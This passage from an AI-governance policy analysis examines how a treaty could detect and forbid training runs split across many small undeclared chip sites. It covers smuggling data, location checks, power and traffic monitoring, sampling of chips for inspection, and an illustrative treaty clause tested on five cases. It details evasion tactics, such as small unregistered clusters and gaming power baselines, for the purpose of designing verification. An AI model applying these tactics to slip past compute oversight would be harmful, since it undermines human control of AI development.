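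It does little about chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced chips. Epoch AI could not link 4.5 million of them to the company that owns them. Further research could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. A year-long run of 10^24 FLOP needs eighty H100s, which is fewer than one in ten thousand of that million.

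Trade records can show that chips have gone missing. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined trade data with Chinese government records and found that universities were among the buyers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 28,000 sites with sixteen chips each.

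None of these figures includes an address. Even the seller may not know it, because its customers resell the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) complains that the number of diverted chips is still unknown, and that to find out which data centres received them, investigators will need the records of Nvidia and all its customers.

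Sales records can also suggest that sites are linked. If one bank account paid for seven pairs of servers in the same month, inspectors would have a reason to check who owns the seven buyers, although a reseller's bulk order would look the same.

### Location checks on chips

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives two milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

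This could show that a chip is still in Malaysia and not in Beijing, which is what export officials want to know. It could not show whether 112 chips in the same city are in one building or seven, or what they compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers such signals, backed by physical inspections, the most practical way to verify location. Its *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that these checks would generate useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' serious shortcomings.

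In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks for some chip exports. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes that version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals or only "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips beforehand.

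The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

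As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Act and two other chip bills were to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely, but the final text could still change. The committee's version covers only chips in foreign countries, but a treaty register would also need to include chips in the United States.

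### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The next table shows how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. The first three rows come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last uses the power draw of two ordinary eight-chip servers.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an observer outside could see |
|---|---|---|
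| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | Probably nothing unusual |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of commercial customers use about 100 kilowatts. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal even 10,000 or more chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a country might secretly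 generate its own power, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply 100,000 H100s.

Power data are more useful at sites that inspectors already know. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, so its power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this rhythm in simulated data for whole facilities. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day.

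In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the current flowing to a real chip to detect training hidden among permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it first needs a recording of permitted work for comparison, and an operator who trains during that recording can make later training appear normal.

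Both methods could expose an operator who claims that a declared cluster only answers customers' questions. The tests compared training only with idle chips or finished models in use, so they don't settle the objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that climate simulations and financial models can draw power in ways similar to training. The tests also checked only whether a site was training, which wouldn't show that two sites were working on the same model.

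### Traffic between sites

Inspectors can use the updates that sites exchange to link them to each other before seeing the model. Each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded about 2 gigabytes roughly every 21 minutes. Encryption would hide the content of these uploads but not their size or timing. Seven companies with no business relationship would be unlikely to send files of the same size on the same schedule for months by coincidence.

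A single site's traffic is weaker evidence, because many businesses upload backups on a fixed schedule. Covenant-72B's participants also exchanged updates only through a storage company, so investigators watching one participant would have needed that company's records to identify the rest.

A treaty could make traffic at declared clusters easier to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the operator can later prove that it ran no undeclared work. The paper explicitly excludes undeclared computers, and if all seven sites are unknown, there is nowhere to install the recording equipment.

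Many evaders might still need a declared cluster at some point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a violator with small secret sites would want to use large monitored sites for heavy computation. Inspectors who reviewed the work there could find methods or data that came from the secret sites. These reviews would not catch a run small enough for the secret sites to finish alone, such as one of 10^24 FLOP.

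### Records of past computation

Shavit's system would let inspectors examine a run after it ended. At random times, about once every ten days in the main example, each chip would save a copy of the model parameters in its memory. It would also compute a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that exact copy, and store it where the operator could not change it. For every hash, the operator would have to produce a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of training and compare the results.

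Checking training transcripts could provide the strongest proof that sites worked together. In a DiLoCo run, every site regularly restarts from parameters that combine updates from all the sites. A transcript covering only one site's training would not reproduce that site's later parameters, so the operator would have to disclose the updates from the other sites.

An operator might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random parameters that anyone can regenerate from a short code. A run that started from a partly trained model would fail this check. But fine-tuning legitimately starts from a trained model, so a treaty would need to let developers declare the earlier model and add its compute to the total.

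Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because inspectors would not need to see the data. The operator would initially hand over only hashes of the transcript. The full records would go into a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connections, and inspectors would learn whether the records passed the tests.

In 2023, researchers had no method of checking training transcripts that was both efficient and provably hard to fool. Two honest runs of the same training diverge slightly, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, which makes forgery easier. Shavit also acknowledges that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

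### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and someone has used 112 of them, sixteen at each of seven sites, for a forbidden run. The fraction involved is f = 0.00112. If inspectors choose n chips at random, each choice misses the run with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one of the 112 is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

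| Chips inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,055 | 90% |
| 4,110 | 99% |

Inspectors gain little by checking several chips at the same small site, because in this example either all the chips there took part or none did. They learn more by checking one chip at each of many sites.

The formula assumes that inspecting any chip used in the run would reveal it. If a chip saves one copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one after 30 days, which raises the number of chips needed for a 90% chance of detection from 2,055 to about 2,160. Copies saved early in the run also don't prove a violation, because the run had not yet passed the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, though a treaty could compensate by having inspectors look for runs half as large.

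Spreading the run over more time barely helps an evader. If the same work took one month instead of a year, it would need about 1,360 chips, and inspectors could find one of them with 177 checks. But they wouldn't know which month to check, so they would need 177 checks every month, or about 2,150 a year. Shavit calculates that a longer run raises the chance of escape by less than 5%.

Pooling chips from several owners hides a run more effectively, because an inspector who audits only one company would see a small part of it. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from all the world's chips. Detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. Detecting runs as small as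 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors.

### Chips missing from the register

All of this applies only to chips that inspectors can choose. If none of the 112 chips is on the register, f is zero, so P is zero for any n, even if inspectors examine all 100,000 registered chips. If the evader had registered 12 of them, 2,055 inspections would have only a 22% chance of finding at least one.

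Random checks can still keep a register accurate if it was complete at the start. An inspector compares each chip's serial number with the register, so a company that secretly sold 112 of its chips would have 112 entries with no matching chip. Inspectors would find one of those gaps as easily as they would find a chip involved in a run. This method can detect registered chips that go missing, but not chips that were never registered. The MIRI draft would allow the chips at a site of sixteen H100s to go unregistered.

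### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal what sensors miss, and a technician may know where the sites are and what they were training. Scher and Thiergart expect that interviews, leaks and other human sources could be ready for use within a year. The formula for sampling chips also gives a rough idea of how the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know about a run. If each person had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 40% with ten people and 99% with a hundred. The 5% is illustrative, and the true figure would be lower for staff chosen for their loyalty.

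Rewards could raise the odds that someone reports a split run. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people for credible information about illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The bill still needed House approval. An AI treaty would have to offer protection as well as money, since someone who exposed a government's own run might have to leave the country.

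A whistleblower's account may be mistaken or malicious, so it works best as a lead. A list of seven addresses, for example, is valuable because inspectors can check it.

### Inspections on request

Inspectors who visit a site can confirm that chips are present, read their serial numbers and check whether they hold records of training. But they need a reason to go to a particular building, and the government there has to let them in. Shavit would count refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

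The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, and satellite images pointed to two sites that might hold the waste. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The refusal helped to establish a violation, but inspectors never got into the two sites to determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

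An AI treaty would face a harder version of this problem because someone can carry sixteen chips out of a building in an afternoon. Inspectors would need to arrive within hours, or have power and network records that show whether the chips had recently been there.

### Small losses over time

The IAEA distinguishes two ways in which a state could take nuclear material from a declared plant. In abrupt diversion, it removes enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within a short time. In protracted diversion, it removes a little at a time over an accounting period, which usually lasts about a year. Cameras, seals and frequent visits are the main protection against abrupt diversion. Against protracted diversion, the agency relies on bookkeeping:

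missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement error limits this method. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, so a steady loss of 8 kilograms a year could look like measurement error. The agency also tracks the running total over several years, because repeated thefts become easier to detect as random errors tend to cancel out.

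Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly. Any discrepancy means either a missing chip or a mistake in the records. But a company with 10,000 chips could claim to have scrapped 20 a year without attracting attention, and after four years it would have 80 to use elsewhere. Shavit proposes an investigation when one owner loses a large number of chips at once, but this wouldn't catch losses of 20 a year. A treaty could close this loophole by requiring a running total of each owner's losses and the remains of every scrapped chip.

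The IAEA also visits more often when a state could turn the material into a weapon quickly, about once a month for separated plutonium. By the same reasoning, the deadline for finding missing chips depends on how quickly they could complete a training run. Eighty H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 970 could do it in a month. A yearly count would be too slow in both cases, because it might not happen until the run had ended.

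### Who must prove what

A single alarm falls far short of proving that a cluster belongs to a split run. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 clusters, seven of them in a split run, with a test that catches 96% of the clusters in the run and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about seven clusters in the run and 100 others, so each flagged cluster would have only a 6% chance of being in the run. If inspectors added a second test that was equally accurate but used unrelated evidence, both tests would flag about six clusters in the run and one other, and a cluster flagged by both would have an 87% chance of being in the run. One alarm would justify asking for records, and two might justify a temporary halt. A finding that a state broke the ban should require something closer to matching parameters from several sites.

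The accuser may be unable to get such evidence, because the accused government controls the buildings. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1949, after mines damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters. It held that Albania's control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the facts together led to a single conclusion. Under an AI treaty, purchase records, power use and synchronised network traffic might together be enough to prove a split run when a government has shut inspectors out.

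Under the IAEA's model agreement, the accuser has less to prove. The board can refer a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material, even without proof that it did. An equivalent rule for AI would make a government explain where its missing chips went. This seems fair for chips that were once on its register, since the government was responsible for keeping track of them. It would be much less fair for chips that a foreign agency only believed had been smuggled in.

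A treaty can avoid much of the difficulty by making an unregistered cluster a violation in itself. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the chips were there and were not registered. They would not need to know what the chips had computed or whether any other site was involved. The penalty could be modest if there was no forbidden training, as with the weather company that split its cluster to avoid paperwork.

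In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 without reporting it to the IAEA. The agency's board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, because the amount was tiny and the experiments had apparently stopped.

This rule doesn't cover a split run if each site is too small to need registering. Unless the register also covers small owners, inspectors must prove that the sites are linked. To help them, the treaty could create a presumption. Once inspectors had specific evidence, such as regular exchanges of files the size of model updates, the treaty body could treat the sites as one run unless the operator produced records that explained the traffic, such as backup logs. An honest company that had kept no records couldn't rebut the presumption, so the presumption would be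 fair only if the treaty had told small owners in advance which records to keep.

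## Wording a clause and testing it on cases

Governments that want to forbid split training runs have little treaty text to copy. The MIRI draft contains several rules against evasion, in different articles. An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture has the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but no rule on splitting.

### What the existing drafts forbid

Scher and colleagues' wording on evasion is mostly about chips. Owners may keep small stocks outside declared facilities only if they don't network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring" or use them for prohibited training. States may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape the duty to declare. But a laboratory that buys a pair of servers for each of fifty addresses has not disaggregated any chips, because the chips were never together.

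The definition of a cluster treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers a training run split across sites connected by ordinary internet lines. However, MIRI concedes that an evader whose site was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited there.

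The rules on training are less detailed. The definition of a training run includes self-play and large searches for the best settings, but the draft doesn't mention merged models, distillation or companies with a common owner. Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser doesn't have to prove that aim. But someone must first show that the run exceeded a limit, which is the difficult part when the run is split up.

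To cover work that crosses borders, the draft forbids members to fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research. Its commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each state is responsible for its part. This duty covers only research, however. For training runs, each state is responsible for entities "within its jurisdiction", so it is unclear whether a state must answer for its companies' foreign subsidiaries.

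Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, asks states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without defining them, so an owner of many small sites could argue that none is large. The treaty is stronger than the MIRI draft in one respect, because its limit applies to AI systems rather than training runs, and members must ban the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. A company that bought an oversized model from a non-member would therefore violate the treaty.

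Miotti also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the cap would exclude almost all of that work. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and isn't taken from any existing draft. It assumes the MIRI draft's numbers and borrows from the banking, tax and arms control rules described in earlier sections.

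> 1. *Aggregation.* A model's compute is all the computation that produced its parameters, wherever and whenever it took place. It includes generating unpublished training data, and training any teacher model that the same operator trained after this agreement took effect. Chips that train the same model count as one cluster.
> 2. *Purpose.* No one shall divide chips or training among sites, companies or stages to avoid a limit or a duty to declare. The treaty body may infer this purpose if the facts leave no other reasonable explanation.
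> 3. *Control.* Companies count as one operator if one owns at least half of the other, if the same owner holds at least half of each, or if one decides in practice how the other uses its chips.
> 4. *Other states.* Each party shall apply these rules to its nationals, its companies and the firms they control, wherever they train. No party shall help a non-party do what this agreement forbids, or make a conflicting agreement.
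> 5. *General ban.* No party shall defeat these limits in any other way, or train a model to give it a capability listed in the annex, whatever the amount of compute. Using a more efficient method does not in itself defeat the limits.

The aggregation rule requires no evidence of motive or ownership, so it is the only one that would stop a well-meaning volunteer network from passing 10^24 FLOP. It fails when the sites are not training a shared model. If a laboratory spread 800 chips over fifty addresses and trained a different small model at each, only its reason for separating the sites would link them, and the purpose rule examines that reason.

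The control rule matters most in distillation. A teacher model's training counts only if "the same operator" trained it, so without the control rule a developer could avoid this by having a sister company train the teacher. The rule on other states extends these provisions to foreign data centres. The general ban covers small training runs that add a dangerous skill to a public model, as well as methods nobody has thought of yet.

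### Five cases

The clause is easier to judge with specific facts:

- A laboratory trains one model on fifty unregistered clusters of sixteen H100s each. Together they pass 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks.
- Three affiliates each train a copy of the same base model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, then average the copies into one model with at least 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP behind it.
- A firm from a member state rents 970 H100s in a non-member state for a month, which is enough for 10^24 FLOP, and trains slightly past the limit.
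- Volunteers with gaming computers as fast as 40 H100s openly train a model with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP.
- A developer finds a better algorithm and needs only 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that used to take 10^24.

| Case | Result under the clause | Facts needed | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty small clusters | Breach of the limit and of the duty to declare | The chips, and proof that they trained one model | Low with matching parameters, higher with only purchase or traffic records |
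| Three affiliates | Breach, for which their common owner answers | Training records for all three copies, and who controls the companies | Low for the total, but the merged model may be weaker than the total suggests |
| Rental in a non-member state | Breach by the firm, and its home state must act | The contract, the firm's owners and what the chips computed | High, because inspectors cannot enter the building |
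| Volunteer network | The run is lawful, but the computers form an undeclared cluster | The run's public logs | High, because the rule covers people who hide nothing |
| Better algorithm | No breach if the developer reported the run and sought no forbidden capability | Compute used and the aim of the training | High if the treaty body stretches the general ban |

Suppose inspectors find only three of the laboratory's fifty clusters. In five weeks, those three can perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the limit. But their 48 H100s trained the same model, so together they already count as an undeclared cluster, and inspectors can prove that violation while they look for the other sites.

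When a firm rents chips abroad, its bill doesn't prove that it trained anything, and the host has no duty to help. The home state could require its companies to keep training logs whenever they rent more than a set number of chips abroad. A firm without logs would then breach that duty, which is much easier to prove than an oversized training run.

**Merging public models.** The affiliates' case is harder if three unrelated companies publish the copies and a student averages them on a laptop. The student has done almost no computation, but the merged model is over the limit. If the clause excused anyone who merged public models, the affiliates could publish their copies and have a friend merge them. A workable compromise is to count the full total against the model but not against the student. The student would have to report the model, nobody could train it further, and the companies would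 be liable if they had planned the merger. A strong model would still be publicly available, which only limits on publication could have prevented.

The MIRI draft has the same difficulty with the volunteers as the illustrative clause. It permits training runs of this size but would still require the networked computers to be in a declared facility. Two hundred people can't move their home computers into a data centre to train a small model, so they need an exemption.

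**The better algorithm.** The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would treat this developer much more strictly. It allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors would refuse the run until the technical body had added the new algorithm. The draft also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That phrase is hard to apply because every efficient method brings some model below a threshold, whatever its inventor intended. A treaty can restrict efficiency research openly, as the draft does elsewhere, or lower the limit. If it treated efficiency gains as circumvention, developers could not tell which improvements were lawful.

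### Safe harbours

A safe harbour should protect people from suspicion and paperwork, but their projects' compute should always count toward the total. Otherwise, a developer could divide a large run into ten exempt projects and merge the results.

Federated learning needs this protection most. It lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only parameter updates. The method is technically similar to DiLoCo, and its network traffic looks the same. Twenty hospitals with one eight-chip server each would have 160 H100s in one network, ten times the limit for an undeclared site. A safe harbour could apply to named participants who kept total training compute below 10^22 FLOP and saved their logs. Inspectors could check the total without seeing patient data.

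Larger medical projects would need permission. The MIRI draft lets its technical body approve exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP, but the United States or China can veto them. A hospital couldn't count on an exception when planning a project. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft also requires supervised access to all the training data, which privacy law might not let the hospital give.

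Open research on distributed training is more controversial, since a published method helps evaders as well as everyone else. Article VIII of the treaty version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts research into all distributed training methods and into methods optimised for consumer hardware. This would cover federated learning on phones. The MIRI draft is narrower and restricts distributed methods only if they would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. But nobody can reliably judge that from an early experiment. The first DiLoCo models had at most 400 million parameters, and less than three years later a descendant of the method trained Covenant-72B.

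A safe harbour could cover published experiments below 10^22 FLOP. The original DiLoCo tests would have qualified easily, while the 10-billion-parameter run by Charles and colleagues, at 1.2 × 10^22, would have needed approval. A weakness of this exemption is that it would limit the models trained but still let knowledge of the methods spread. However, inspectors need that knowledge too. Rahman built the simulator behind MIRI's memory limit from published experiments, and if such research had been completely banned, the drafters would not have known how large the gap was.

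Declared multi-site training is the easiest case to protect from the clause. If a company registers all its linked data centres and reports the run's total compute across them, it has withheld nothing, and the treaty body has no reason to ask why it didn't build in one place.

Whether prior notice should earn protection depends on what the notice contains. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft already requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before the run starts, not just notice. Below that level, an operator could voluntarily submit a notice listing every site, the expected compute and any earlier models. In return, the treaty body would presume that the operator had an honest reason for using several sites, and would treat any counting error as accidental.

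That protection should end if the run differs from the notice, and silence from the treaty body shouldn't count as approval. Otherwise companies would file vague notices for everything they might want to do. The notices would also need the same confidentiality as a register of chip owners.

### Responses to a suspected breach

Consultation does little harm when the suspicion is wrong, so a government should need only modest evidence to start it. Miotti's draft leaves disputes to negotiation and sets no deadline. Under the MIRI draft, the accused government must acknowledge a request for clarification within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the MIRI draft's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Excluding the Council's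 deliberations, the process takes about six days, a fifth of the length of a month-long training run on rented chips.

The Council is the weak point because it needs consensus to approve an inspection, so either of its two initial members, the United States and China, could block a case against itself. If the draft adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's default, an inspection would go ahead unless both governments objected.

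Suspending chip deliveries is a stronger response but still reversible, so it suits cases where the evidence is good but incomplete. It does not affect chips that an evader already has. Rahman discusses a proposal for chips that run only with a temporary licence and would stop working if renewal were refused. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a related idea in which governments hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Finke assumes that no such system will exist and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A treaty that relied on reputation would depend even more on the quality of the evidence, because other governments would have to believe the findings.

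The MIRI draft also lets the Council call for sanctions, demand that a violator give up hardware, or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against anyone whom credible evidence shows to be pursuing superintelligence. The draft's presumption about motive makes this dangerous, because an operator who miscounted and finished at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. The draft does require force to be necessary and proportionate, but a treaty should also forbid force based on that presumption alone, because a mistaken strike, unlike a mistaken request for records, can't be undone.

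Withdrawal is a poor remedy for a state whose rival has cheated. Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters, so it would lose its chips while the rival kept training. Finke prefers four months' notice, based on the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, because members may need to respond to a non-member that is catching up. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

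Shorter notice would make it easier to leave the treaty, but a state that left would no longer be bound by the limits, and others might follow. Under the law of treaties, a state particularly affected by a serious breach can instead suspend the treaty towards the violator alone. It could stop sharing records with that government or shipping chips to it, and still observe the limit on training.

### Lower thresholds or broader wording

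Lowering the threshold and broadening the wording solve different problems. If the limit fell to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer with the better algorithm would reach it, but the laboratory with fifty clusters would be no easier to find. Broader wording would link the fifty clusters, but the developer with the better algorithm would still fall below the current limit.

Lowering the thresholds also has limits. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to have the same effect. A single undeclared site with sixteen H100s can perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so an evader would no longer need to split the training. To keep the original margin of five sites, drafters would have to cut the maximum size of an undeclared site to about two H100s, which would bring many more ordinary owners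 under the rules. Scher and colleagues expect that, without limits on research, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Progress can also come in jumps that no schedule accounts for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress.

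Broad wording is better at covering new methods, but it can cover too much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks regulators could govern it only by controlling every network of computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a good objection to a clause that forbids computers to cooperate, but a weaker one to a clause that applies only to large training runs, though the volunteers' case shows how easily the wording of one can turn into the other.

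The treaty also has to specify who can change the numbers. Miotti would have all members review the limit every year in Geneva, and an agency would later adjust it. With threefold annual progress, a limit changed once a year could be almost three times too high by the next meeting. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A developer whose run was suddenly too large could wait a month and hope for an American or Chinese veto. It would be safer for a lower limit to stay in force until the Council agreed to restore the old one. The lower limit should also apply to unfinished runs after a short grace period, or developers would start long runs early to keep the higher limit.

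Raising a limit should be harder, because nobody can take back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Finke suggests a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out what would make higher limits safe. If members couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A drawback of any fixed end date, Finke notes, is that developers who expect the limits to expire can prepare for that day. Under a compute limit, they might collect chips at many small sites.

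A model's capability is hard to predict before training but can be measured afterwards, so tests of finished models could provide evidence for raising or lowering the thresholds. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. According to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI propozon kufizime për superinteligjencën për të ruajtur kontrollin njerëzor*, OpenAI has proposed industry limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safeguards improve.

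Changes to the wording need a slower procedure than changes to the numbers. In the MIRI draft, the Council can amend any article by consensus, and other members can only make recommendations. This would let two governments close a loophole within days. It would also let them redefine a training run to suit their own companies, and countries that host large data centres would have no vote. Putting changes in the definitions to a vote of all members, and leaving the numbers to the technical body, would reduce that risk without delaying urgent changes to the limit.
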